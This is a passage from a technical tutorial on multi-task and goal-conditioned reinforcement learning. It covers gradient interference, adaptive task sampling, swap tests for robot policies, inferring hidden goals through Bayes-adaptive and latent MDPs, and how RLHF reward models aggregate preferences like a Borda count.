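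*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced a well-known remedy called PCGrad. It treats two gradients as conflicting if their dot product is negative, which means that they point more than 90 degrees apart. It then removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g_west − (g_west·g_east / |g_east|²) · g_east

Here the dot product is −8. The projected gradients are (0.8, 1.6) for west and (0, 1) for east, and their average is (0.4, 1.3).

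| Update | Effect on west deliveries | Effect on east deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, (1, 0.5) | +4 | −1.5 |
| After projection, (0.4, 1.3) | +1.6 | +0.5 |

Both goals now improve, although west improves more slowly. But projection cannot replace the goal as an input. When a policy that doesn't receive the address is at the middle of the corridor, its two gradients are exact opposites, so projection removes both completely and the policy stays where it is.

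*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear overall objective, which makes its behaviour hard to analyse with many tasks. PCGrad's convergence proof covers only two tasks with convex losses. PCGrad also works best when it applies the projections in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always the right step.

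The amount of interference between tasks also depends on the training method. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) compares the gradients of different tasks in language models and finds much more interference when the models imitate examples than when they learn from rewards. If the same holds for robots, policies trained on demonstrations will need more protection from interference than policies trained on rewards.

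### Larger networks and learned task embeddings

Recent evidence favours larger networks over special treatment of the gradients. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain network with three designs that reduce interference by routing tasks through different parts of a network or combining shared parts differently for each task. On Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm has to learn 10 or 50 tasks, such as closing a door or pressing a button, the plain network matched or beat these designs when it had as many parameters. McLean and colleagues also cite earlier work in which gradient projection did not clearly outperform well-regularised training.

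Most of the benefit came from the critic. On the ten-task benchmark, shrinking the actor's layers from 1,024 units to 400 or 200 made little difference, but doing the same to the critic reduced performance substantially. This makes sense because the critic must represent separate values for each task, while the actor only has to select the best action.

Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, went further, with value networks of up to a billion parameters and tests on 283 tasks. On a set of nine humanoid tasks, gradient conflicts became less frequent as the networks grew. Increasing the size of the value network accounted for about 60% of the improvement from their method. The rest came from two other changes:

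- They changed the error measure and rescaled the rewards. With the usual squared error, a task that pays larger rewards also produces larger errors, so it dominates the updates even if it is no more important.
- They gave each task a learned embedding, which enters the network alongside the state. Training adjusts it to predict values better, so similar tasks can end up with similar embeddings.

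The common alternative to an embedding is to give each task its own output layer on top of a shared network. On the humanoid tasks, embeddings did better at every network size, and separate output layers beat single-task training only once the network was large enough.

Size is not the only factor, though. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026) restricted an agent's internal representation to a small number of dimensions and found that this did not harm its learning on Meta-World's multi-task benchmark. *DaCe-DT* (2026) still describes interference as a fundamental unsolved problem for agents that learn many tasks from fixed recordings. Nauman and colleagues' agents collected their own data, so their results may not apply there.

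### Which goals get the training

An ideal goal-conditioned policy is best for every goal that has some chance of appearing, whatever the goal distribution p(g). This no longer holds when the network is too small or training is too short. Suppose a robot delivers parcels to ten addresses, but its network can learn only eight. If the two least common addresses each receive 1% of parcels, the robot gets its highest average score by learning the other eight. It then scores 0.98 but never delivers a parcel to those two addresses.

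Sampling goals with equal probability doesn't guarantee that the policy learns them equally well either, because some goals take longer to learn. Suppose nine addresses need 2,000 practice deliveries each and the tenth, at the end of a maze of corridors, needs 40,000. A budget of 100,000 deliveries is more than enough for all ten. But if training divides the budget evenly, the tenth address gets only 10,000 deliveries and the robot never learns the route.

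Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, propose an algorithm called DRATS that moves practice to the goals that need it most. For each goal, it measures the shortfall between a target return and the current return, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then tries to minimise the largest shortfall by gradually moving the sampling probabilities towards

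q(g) ∝ exp(η · shortfall_g)

where η controls how strongly it favours the worst goals. With η = 2 and shortfalls of 0.9 and 0.1, the worse of two goals would get 83% of the practice. Every goal keeps a minimum probability, so the agent does not forget it.

The DRATS experiments used six simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, and both Meta-World benchmarks. DRATS was the only method that learned to control both the ant and the humanoid. It spent 40% to 70% of its practice on the ant during the first 50 million steps, whereas the other methods spent about 30% for most of training and made no progress with it. On Meta-World, DRATS had the highest average return, mainly because it did better on the hardest tasks. On the 50-task benchmark, favouring the tasks on which the agent was improving fastest worked no better than sampling all tasks evenly, because the fastest-improving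 tasks were usually the easy ones.

Changing the sampling in this way helps only a policy that receives its goal, since a goal-agnostic policy would settle on a different compromise. DRATS also depends on good targets. If it uses the highest return seen so far as the target, a goal the agent has never done well on can appear solved. If the target is out of reach, DRATS will keep sampling that goal even though more practice cannot help.

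Other recent methods follow a similar principle. *T3S* (2026) selects tasks more often when the agent has made little progress on them and is learning them slowly. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) stores each task's experience separately and controls how much of each enters an update, so that common tasks cannot crowd out difficult ones.

### Four tests for a trained policy

A designer can look for these faults with four tests, starting with the easiest to run. The first two are to hide the goal and to swap it for another in the same scene. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran both on three robot models that had already learned LIBERO's tasks. All figures are success rates.

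| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal instructions | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| Blank instructions, scene identifies the task | 88.8% | 23.5% | 65.5% |
| Blank instructions, scene fits ten tasks | 10.0% | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Swapped instructions, robot does the new task | 0.4% | 9.6% | 13.2% |
| Swapped instructions, robot does its old task | 78.6% | 45.0% | 60.9% |

One check is to hide the goal from the policy. If it scores nearly as well without the goal, it can infer the goal from the test scenes, and a high score on them is no evidence that it uses the goal it is given. The tests, and preferably the training data, should then include scenes that allow several tasks. If the score falls to the level of guessing, the policy needs its goal in those scenes. OpenVLA-OFT's score fell this far on the Goal suite, where one scene allows ten tasks, although *LIBERO-Plus*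 found a significant drop for that model only on the Long suite.

A blank instruction may itself disrupt the policy, so a large drop does not prove that the policy follows its goal everywhere. π0 did badly with blank instructions in every suite, yet it often carried out its old task when given a different instruction.

**The designer should swap the goal while keeping the scene unchanged**, in situations where the two goals require different actions. For the delivery robot, this means placing it in the blue lobby with a parcel for the east flat. Fang and colleagues kept LIBERO's scene layouts but gave instructions for other tasks that were possible there. Some of these tasks involved objects their robot had never handled, so failure alone would not show that it was ignoring the instruction. They also counted how often it carried out the task it had practised in that scene, which is the sign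 that it was using the scene as a shortcut.

OpenVLA-OFT behaved like the robot that uses the address only in the white lobby. It succeeded in 98% of trials on the Goal suite, where it had to use the instruction, but almost never followed a new instruction in a scene that it associated with one task. In one group of scenes, removing the object of the old task raised the three models' average success at the new tasks from 20% to 40%, so the models were already able to do some of the tasks they had failed.

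The most direct remedy is to train on data that pairs the same scene with different instructions. *CAST* (2025) adds such examples to existing recordings. When several objects made the task ambiguous, the retrained policy succeeded twice as often as one trained on the original labels. LangForce and staged training are alternatives when new data is too expensive.

If retraining is impossible, Fang and colleagues' guidance method can exaggerate the effect of the instruction while the robot runs. It computes one action with the instruction and one without, and then outputs

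a = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without)

Suppose the policy steers at 0 given only the scene, and at 0.3 when it is also given the instruction. With ω = 2, the method doubles that difference and the robot steers at 0.6. When a separately trained image-only model supplied a_without, π0.5 did the new task in 21.7% of trials, up from 13.2%, and its old task in 36.2%, down from 60.9%. The method can only amplify an existing response to the instruction, so it changes nothing if the actions with and without the instruction are the same.

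Scoring each goal separately can show that a policy does badly on a few goals even though it passes the swap test. To find out why, the designer can train a specialist policy on one of those goals alone. If the specialist fails too, the goal is hard in itself, and relabelling or better exploration may help. If the specialist succeeds, the shared policy either had too little practice on that goal or suffered interference from the others. More practice, for instance through adaptive sampling, is the simpler remedy to try first. If that doesn't help and the goal's gradient often conflicts with those of other goals, a larger critic and learned task embeddings are worth trying next. A policy that carries out one goal when given another may have trouble distinguishing their codes, which is the problem DAIL addresses.

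To show whether a policy uses its goal, a test with unseen goals must change the task as well as the wording. Xu and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO's Object tasks. The models succeeded in 90% to 98% of trials when the instruction was reworded, but in at most 1% when it named a different object. A policy that ignores its instructions would pass the rewording test, because the task stays the same. New combinations of instructions are a harder test. On a physical robot, π0.5 and APT both followed two instructions given one after the other. When a single prompt contained both instructions, π0.5 almost always failed and tended to keep repeating the first task, while APT still did well.

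If a policy passes the swap test with familiar goals but fails with new ones, it needs more varied goals in training or an encoding that shows how new goals relate to old ones. A set of learned task embeddings has no entry for a new task, so the designer has to supply one. Nauman and colleagues tried keeping the network fixed and fitting a new embedding from fewer than a thousand steps on the new task.

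## Inferring the goal when nobody states it

Even a policy that uses its goal well needs someone to supply one, and often nobody does. People open a music service without describing their taste, and a patient may have an undiagnosed illness. But a policy that remembers its past rewards can use them as evidence about the goal, so the averaged-reward result no longer applies.

### Ten deliveries to one unknown address

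Suppose the delivery robot has ten parcels for the same resident, who is equally likely to live in the west flat or the east flat. The robot isn't told which flat, but it sees the reward for each delivery before it makes the next.

If the robot leaves all ten parcels in the lobby, it earns 6. The reward there is 0.6 per parcel under either address, so the robot learns nothing about which address is correct. If it tries the west flat first, it is right half the time and earns 10 in total. The other half of the time, it earns nothing for the first parcel, takes the other nine to the east flat and earns 9. The average is 9.5, compared with 10 for a robot that is given the address.

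On the first parcel, choosing the west flat scores 0.1 less than choosing the lobby, but the robot then gains 0.4 on each of the other nine. A policy without memory can't make that later gain, so it stays with the lobby. The robot loses 0.4 for every parcel it leaves in the lobby before it starts looking, and by the last parcel looking no longer helps.

Memory helps less when there are more places to look. In a building with ten equally likely flats, a robot that tries them one after another earns 5.5 on average over ten parcels. It would earn 6 by using the lobby every time, so it should still do that. Over twenty parcels, searching is better because it earns 15.5 on average, compared with 12 for the lobby.

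### Updating the belief

The robot's **belief** b(g) is the probability of each goal given everything that has happened so far. After action a in state s earns reward r, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b_new(g) = b(g) · P(r|s,a,g) / Σ_g' b(g') · P(r|s,a,g')

In the example above, one delivery to a flat reveals where the resident lives, because a delivery to the west flat cannot give a reward of 0 if the resident lives there. Real feedback is seldom this clear. Suppose the right resident confirms only 80% of deliveries, a neighbour confirms 20% of deliveries to the wrong flat, and each confirmation gives a reward of 1. Delivering to the lobby still gives a reward of 0.6.

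| Result at the west flat | Calculation | Belief in west |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.50 |
| Confirmed | 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) | 0.80 |
| Confirmed | 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) | 0.94 |
| Not confirmed | 0.94 × 0.2 / (0.94 × 0.2 + 0.06 × 0.8) | 0.80 |

Each confirmation multiplies the odds on west by four, and each missing confirmation divides them by four. With belief b, the west flat earns 0.2 + 0.6b on average, which beats the lobby only if b is above 2/3. But a robot with a belief of 0.5 should still try a flat if it has at least three parcels left, because the result will improve its later choices. With one or two left, it should use the lobby. The best policy, found by working backwards from the last parcel, averages about 7.2 over the ten deliveries, compared with 6 for the lobby and 8 for a robot that was told the address.

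If we treat the pair (s,b) as the state, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP again. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) describes this construction, called a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and calls its best policy Bayes-optimal. That policy, π(a|s,b), resembles a goal-conditioned policy that receives a belief in place of a goal. It explores only as far as exploring raises its return in the time available.

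### Latent MDPs

The general form of this problem is the **latent MDP**, in which the environment draws one of M candidate MDPs at the start of each H-step episode. It is the multi-model MDP from earlier, except that the policy may now use the whole history of the episode.

When the candidates also differ in their transitions, the agent can learn from the states it reaches as well as the rewards it receives. Kwon and colleagues' belief update for this case multiplies b(g) by both the probability of the next state and the probability of the reward.

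In a **reward-mixing MDP**, only the rewards differ between goals, as is usual when the goal is hidden. The next state has the same probability under every goal, so it cancels out of the belief update, and rewards are the only evidence of the goal.

### Why averages don't identify the reward functions

The belief update needs P(r|s,a,g), the probability of each reward under each goal. A designer who knows the reward functions can write these probabilities down. An agent that never finds out which goal applied, even in training, has to learn them from episodes in which the goals are mixed together.

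Averages leave out how rewards vary together within an episode, as the earlier two-parcel example showed. With unreliable confirmations, both flats average 0.5, as they would in a building where each delivery had an even chance of confirmation regardless of who the parcel was for.

To tell the two buildings apart, the robot can take one parcel to each flat. In the first building, both deliveries earn a reward with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, whichever address is correct. If the two rewards were unrelated, the probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference is −0.09 in the first building, because a reward at one door makes a reward at the other less likely, and zero in the second.

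Kwon and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for two equally likely reward functions, r_1 and r_2. Write x for a state and action together, and let d(x) = (r_1(x) − r_2(x))/2, using the expected rewards. Then

E[reward at x × reward at y] − r̄(x) · r̄(y) = d(x) · d(y)

For the two flats, d is 0.3 and −0.3, and the product is −0.09 as before. With three such products for x, y and z, none of them zero, the agent can solve for the size of d(x), because

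d(x)² = [d(x)d(y)] · [d(x)d(z)] / [d(y)d(z)]

The reward functions are then r̄ + d and r̄ − d. Reversing the sign of d everywhere only swaps the names of the two goals, which does no harm when they are equally likely.

The agent has to visit x and y in the same episode to measure their product, and for some pairs that is impossible. The agent may then be unable to recover the reward functions. Kwon and colleagues prove that it can still find a near-optimal policy. It concentrates on the pairs it can visit together, which is enough because no later policy can visit the other pairs together either.

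### How many episodes learning takes

Learning becomes much harder as the number of hidden goals grows. In the table, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and ε is the largest shortfall from the best return that the designer will accept. The entries leave out other factors, such as episode length.

| What is hidden | Episodes that suffice | Episodes that some problems need |
|---|---|---|
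| One of two equally likely reward functions | (SA)² / ε² | (SA)² / ε² |
| One of M reward functions | (SA)^min(2M−1, H) / ε² | (SA)^Ω(√M) / ε² |
| One of M complete MDPs | (SA)^O(M) | (SA)^M |

The notation Ω(√M) means at least a constant times √M, and O(M) means at most a constant times M. With 25 places and four moves, SA is 100, so the first factor is 10,000 for two reward functions. For five reward functions, the upper bound has a factor of 100⁹, or a billion billion.

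*Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) proves the bounds for M reward functions and improves the dependence on ε for two. Its method measures how up to 2M − 1 rewards vary together. To show that the amount of data needed cannot be small in general, the paper constructs a problem with one correct action at each step. Every shorter combination of rewards looks like coin tosses, and only the complete correct sequence of actions reveals any information, so the agent has to try almost all the sequences. If each goal's rewards are deterministic, however, the exponent in the upper bound grows only with the logarithm of M.

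Hidden transitions are harder. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) restates an example with n candidate MDPs, n + 1 states, n + 1 steps and A actions, in which any algorithm needs on the order of A^(n−1) samples. With seven candidates and ten actions, that is about a million samples for a problem with eight states. For a long time, every known general algorithm needed a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithm that does better, for a fixed number of candidates and episodes with more than twice as many steps as there are candidates.

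Learning takes far fewer samples when episodes are long, provided the goals are easy to tell apart. The agent can work out which episodes shared a goal, group them and learn about each group separately. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022) shows this for problems without states. If every pair of goals has some action that clearly separates them, and an episode is long enough to identify the goal, the number of samples needed falls from exponential to polynomial. This holds even when the episode is too short to try every action.

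These bounds apply to an agent that has to learn everything with the goal hidden. In a simulator, the designer usually sets the goal and can reveal it to the training procedure, even if the finished policy will never receive it. Revealing the goal during training removes most of the statistical problem, but not the computation that planning requires.

### The cost of planning with a history

According to Kwon and colleagues, finding the exact best policy for a latent MDP is PSPACE-hard even when every reward function is known. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes.

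Approximate planning is possible when there are few goals. Point-based value iteration calculates the best action at a set of sample beliefs and uses the results for nearby beliefs. With two goals, a belief is a single number, and 101 points cover it in steps of 0.01. Five goals require about 4.6 million points at the same spacing. The running time therefore grows exponentially with the number of goals. For two reward functions, it is proportional to H⁵SA/ε², which is manageable for small problems.

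### When past rewards are no help

The robot can only learn from a reward that arrives while it still has a decision to make. If the building manager reports all ten results at the end of the day, the robot's belief stays at 0.5 all day and the lobby is again the best choice. A memory that lasts until the next day would help only if the next day's parcels were for the same resident.

The goal must also last long enough. Suppose the address switches between parcels with probability c and the result of each delivery is clear. A robot that returns to the address it last found is right with probability 1 − c. This beats the lobby if c is below 0.4.

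A policy may also receive no rewards once it is in use. During training, a simulator can provide a reward at every step, but a robot in a real building may never receive a signal showing whether the resident was pleased. A policy that learned to infer its goal from rewards can't do so without them, though other observations, such as the resident's name on a door, may still help.

### Training a network to infer the goal

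Exact beliefs about the goal can't be computed in large problems, so researchers train networks to approximate them. In meta-reinforcement learning, as this field is called, the policy trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one.

RL², which two groups proposed in 2016, is the simplest design. The policy is a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from step to step. At each step it receives the current state and its previous action and reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the network to collect as much reward as possible over the whole encounter with a task. The design includes no explicit beliefs, but training favours remembering which flat gave a reward because that memory helps the network collect more.

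VariBAD makes the belief explicit with a recurrent encoder that turns the history into a probability distribution over a short vector m, which represents the task. The policy receives the state and the distribution's mean and spread, so its actions can depend on how uncertain the task is. A second network, the decoder, learns to predict every state and reward in the encounter from m, including future ones. This objective trains the encoder to keep whatever distinguishes one task from another. Neither network needs task labels, and the trained agent runs without the decoder. If we remove the decoder and its training objective, VariBAD reduces to RL².

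PEARL also learns a distribution over tasks but uses it in a way close to **posterior sampling**. The agent samples one task from its belief, acts for a while as if that task were certain, then updates the belief and samples again. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VariBAD as a combination of RL² and PEARL.

Posterior sampling avoids planning over beliefs, but it never uses the lobby, even when doing so would earn more. With ten parcels and clear results, it picks a flat at random, learns the address and averages 9.5, which is as good as possible. With a single parcel, it still picks a flat and averages 0.5, although it would earn 0.6 by using the lobby. This is because it always acts as if it were certain of the address, and the lobby is not the best choice for any one address.

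### Inferring the goal compared with being told it

Zintgraf and colleagues compared these approaches with a policy that receives the goal. Their agent starts in a corner of a 5 × 5 grid, and the goal is in an unknown cell away from the start. The agent earns 1 for each step on the goal and loses 0.1 for each step elsewhere. After 15 steps it returns to the start, and the goal stays in the same cell.

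| Policy | First episode in which it matches the policy that knows the goal |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 2 |
| VariBAD | 3 |
| Posterior sampling | 6 |

The Bayes-optimal policy searches the possible cells in an efficient order, finds the goal in the first episode and walks straight to it in the second. Posterior sampling picks one possible cell, takes the shortest route there and then picks another, so it keeps crossing cells it has already checked. VariBAD, averaged over 20 training runs, came close to the Bayes-optimal policy. In this task, being told the goal therefore helps a lot in the first episode but hardly at all after the second.

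They also tested four simulated walking and running tasks. In some, the agent had to discover which direction or speed earned the reward. VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode and nearly matched a policy that knew the task, although RL² trained less stably than VariBAD and did worse on one of the running tasks. PEARL only began to do well in the third episode. It then slightly outscored the policy that knew the task, which should be impossible if both policies are ideally trained. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that PEARL's underlying algorithm was better. As with the information gap, the difference between trained policies reflects both the value of knowing the goal and how well each policy was trained.

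These tasks give useful rewards almost from the first step. An agent that had to complete a long, difficult task to discover the goal would take far longer to catch up.

### Many tasks without labels

A general agent would have to work out which of many very different tasks it faces. Recognising the task is often relatively easy. A robot arm's first observation may show whether it should open a door or move a block, so the arm only needs the reward to infer finer details, such as where the block should go. Training one network on so many tasks at once is harder. Several remedies from the last section, such as learned task embeddings, rely on task labels, which an agent that has to infer its task doesn't have.

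*AMAGO-2* (Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues, 2024) keeps the basic idea of RL² but uses a transformer, which can look back over a long history. Its main changes stop tasks with large rewards from dominating training. The critic classifies each return into one of a set of ranges instead of predicting the number. The actor imitates its own past actions that the critic rates above average, and weights them all equally however large the advantage. Neither change requires anyone to identify the task.

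After 100 million steps on 45 Meta-World tasks, AMAGO-2's success rate was more than twice that of the original RL² results at the same point, and 1.4 times what RL² reached after 400 million. To check the explanation, Grigsby and colleagues trained on five video games and multiplied the rewards of one game by 100 while dividing those of another by 10. With the usual objectives, the agent kept most of its skill at the game with the larger rewards and failed to improve at the other four. The new objectives were much less sensitive to the change.

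The results also show that some benchmarks require little adaptation. On BabyAI, the agent had two attempts at each level but did better on the second in only a few tasks. It received a written description of the task from the start, so it could learn the layout from the first attempt but little more about the goal.

### Adding past rewards to a policy that imitates

A cloned policy can receive past rewards too. Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024), in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, trained a single network, JAT, to imitate experts at video games, robot manipulation and other tasks. An earlier system, Gato, needed a demonstration at the start to tell which task to do. Instead of a demonstration, JAT receives the latest reward with each observation.

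To measure the effect of the rewards, they trained JAT on ten Meta-World tasks with and without them. Without rewards, it already reached 97.6% of the experts' score. The version with rewards did better in 51.8% of comparisons between runs of the two, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. They call this a small but significant benefit, though the range includes 50%, which would mean no benefit.

The 97.6% is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, so a few complete failures would not affect it. The difference between the versions was larger in the ordinary mean, which Gallouédec and colleagues attribute to a few tasks that the agent often failed to identify. The starting scene was enough to identify most of the ten tasks.

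Imitation may also limit how well a policy can use rewards to infer its task. The experts knew their tasks, so the recordings contain no examples of someone starting the wrong task, noticing the poor rewards and changing course. Similarly, a robot cloned from couriers who knew the address would have no example to follow after a failed delivery to the west flat. An agent trained by reward, as in RL², makes such mistakes itself and can learn to recover from them.

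### Transformers that adapt from context

Much recent work relies on transformers' ability to infer a task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. A well-known example, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), is trained to predict the best action for a task from records of actions and rewards in that task. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) removes the need to know the best action during training. It instead learns from the records of imperfect policies, giving more weight to actions that it estimates were better than usual.

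In theory, a DPT with unlimited data and capacity performs posterior sampling, so it would also avoid the lobby. Because its training labels are always "west" or "east", with no history it should split its choices between the two flats, like the robot cloned from couriers.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained models live up to the theory. They used bandit problems, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown average rewards. A true posterior sampler has to pass two checks:

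- The order of the evidence must not matter. Two confirmations and one failure at the west flat should lead to the same belief in any order.
- The agent must not expect its own belief to drift. If the robot's belief in west is 0.8, its next delivery there will be confirmed with probability 0.68, which raises the belief to 0.94, and otherwise the belief falls to 0.5. The average, 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5, is still 0.8.

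DPT failed the check on order in every setting. The other check requires reward predictions, which DPT doesn't make, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that predict rewards. Both variants failed both checks. Some models failed even though they earned almost as much reward as a true posterior sampler. Forcing the network to ignore the order of its evidence did not remove the violations.

A designer can therefore use such a model for its performance but should be wary of reading its action probabilities as beliefs. If it puts 80% on the west flat, that doesn't mean the parcel has an 80% chance of belonging there. This matters most when something else relies on the number, such as a rule for when to ask a person.

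### Inferring or asking

The robot could also ask the resident for the address. A correct answer is worth the difference between what the robot would earn if told and the best it could do by inference:

| Situation | Best without asking | Told the address | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parcel, two flats | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ten parcels, two flats, clear results | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Ten parcels, two flats, unreliable confirmations | 7.2 | 8 | 0.8 |
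| Ten parcels, ten flats, clear results | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Twenty parcels, ten flats, clear results | 15.5 | 20 | 4.5 |

Without memory, an answer would be worth 4 over ten parcels for two flats. When the results are clear, inference recovers all but 0.5 of that, so asking is not worthwhile if it reduces the reward by more than 0.5. With ten flats, the search takes too long, and the answer keeps its full value. Asking is also more useful when mistakes carry a large penalty. If a wrong delivery lost the parcel and carried a penalty of 8, trying the west flat first would average 5.5 over ten parcels. The robot would do better to keep using the lobby for 6, so an answer would again be worth 4.

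The designer can treat asking as another action, with a negative reward for the resident's trouble, and use the reply as evidence in Bayes' rule. The Bayes-optimal policy will then ask when doing so increases the expected total reward. It should usually ask early, because an early answer can improve more decisions and later rewards may reveal the goal anyway.

People who can't state their goal may still be able to say which of two examples of behaviour they prefer. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) uses such preferences in place of rewards. At the start of a new task, the agent receives one trajectory that someone preferred and one that they rejected. A learned model uses the pair to estimate rewards for other recorded steps, and the policy infers the task from those estimates. This could work for a robot that receives no rewards once deployed.

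However, a comparison gives less information than a direct answer. Each choice between two options gives at most one bit, and identifying one of ten equally likely flats takes about 3.3 bits. The robot could need four comparisons to learn the flat number, which the resident could have simply stated. If the robot went to the wrong flat in both examples, the resident's choice between them might reveal nothing about the address.

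## Language models trained on many people's preferences

People who compare two chatbot answers often disagree about which is better, for example because one wants a short reply and another wants every exception listed. Developers train language models on such choices, usually without telling the model who made them. The hidden goal is then whose preferences to satisfy, and training again produces a compromise. This compromise differs from the one that averaging rewards would predict, because people choose between answers instead of giving them numerical rewards.

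### From choices to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x,y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a score 1 point higher for y predicts that people will choose y 73% of the time. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

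The language model is the policy, with the prompt as its state and the answer as its action. It trains to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result:

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x,y))

Here π_base is the model before this stage, and β sets how much the reward counts against the penalty.

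Neither the reward model nor the policy takes the identity of the person judging, h, as input. The data therefore give them only the choice probabilities averaged over people, Σ_h p(h) · P(y beats y′|x,h). *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward model scores the two answers about equally, so it satisfies neither user.

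### The standard fit counts votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with more than two answers, the standard fit ranks them by a voting rule called the **Borda count**. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the alternatives. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score.

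Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, the slope of the error with respect to each score is zero, which means that

Σ_z P(y beats z) = Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z))

The sums run over all answers z, and an answer ties with itself. The left side is the Borda count, up to a constant factor. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score. They trace this identity to Ernst Zermelo's work on ranking players in tournaments.

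### Five people choose a colour

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows how the rule can produce a result that goes against a majority's preference. In the example, five people rank three colours from best to worst. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. The table shows how many people prefer each colour to each alternative.

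| Colour | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red wins 7 to 6, although three of the five people prefer blue to everything else. With blue's score set to 0, the Bradley–Terry fit gives red 0.31 and green −1.24. It predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. No three scores can reproduce all three results, and the fit gets red against blue wrong partly because red's unanimous win over green raises red's score.

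Training can turn this small lead into near-certainty. If the language model starts with equal odds on the three colours, after training it answers "red" 51% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 10.

The result also depends on which answers people compare. Without green, blue beats red three votes to two. With two near-identical greens, red's lead over blue grows from one vote to three. This matters for language models because they often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, though the designer still has to define "close".

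Voters can exploit the rule too. Suppose the two red supporters really prefer blue to green. If they say so, blue beats red 8 to 7. If they pretend to prefer green, blue's total falls to 6 and red wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who rate a model's answers have the same incentive to misreport.

### How votes differ from average rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is also an average over people, but of ranks instead of rewards, so it leaves out how strongly anyone feels. In the colour example, each person in effect gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last, and the totals are again 7, 6 and 2.

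Suppose five people each give their favourite colour a reward of 1 and their least favourite 0. Three like blue best, and two like red best and blue least. If the three blue supporters give red 0.9, red averages 0.94 and blue 0.6. If they give red only 0.1, red averages 0.46, below blue's 0.6. The rankings are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only these rankings can tell which colour has the higher average reward.

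A majority with weak preferences can therefore outvote a minority with much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning it has a reward of −1 for the 80% of users who find it a slight nuisance, and 20 for the rest. The average reward is 3.2, but 80% of users would vote against mentioning it.

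Averaging rewards is also risky, as they point out, because it gives the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences. The two rules rank answers in the same order when disagreement acts like random noise of the same kind for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition because the grant matters far more to one group than to the other.

A real reward model may not follow the Borda count exactly, because its network cannot score each answer independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model that scores answers with a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer below another even when everybody prefers the first.

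### Measuring disagreement

A designer who doesn't know who made each choice can still estimate how much people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose **distributional preference learning**, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and fits them with

P(y beats y′) = Φ( (μ(y) − μ(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²) )

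where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s marks an answer that people score very differently.

The test of this idea used data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The method did not receive the raters' instructions. In models trained on one kind of data, the answers explained 89% or 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the kind. This fell to 53% when the two kinds were mixed, which correctly indicated that information affecting the raters' choices was missing.

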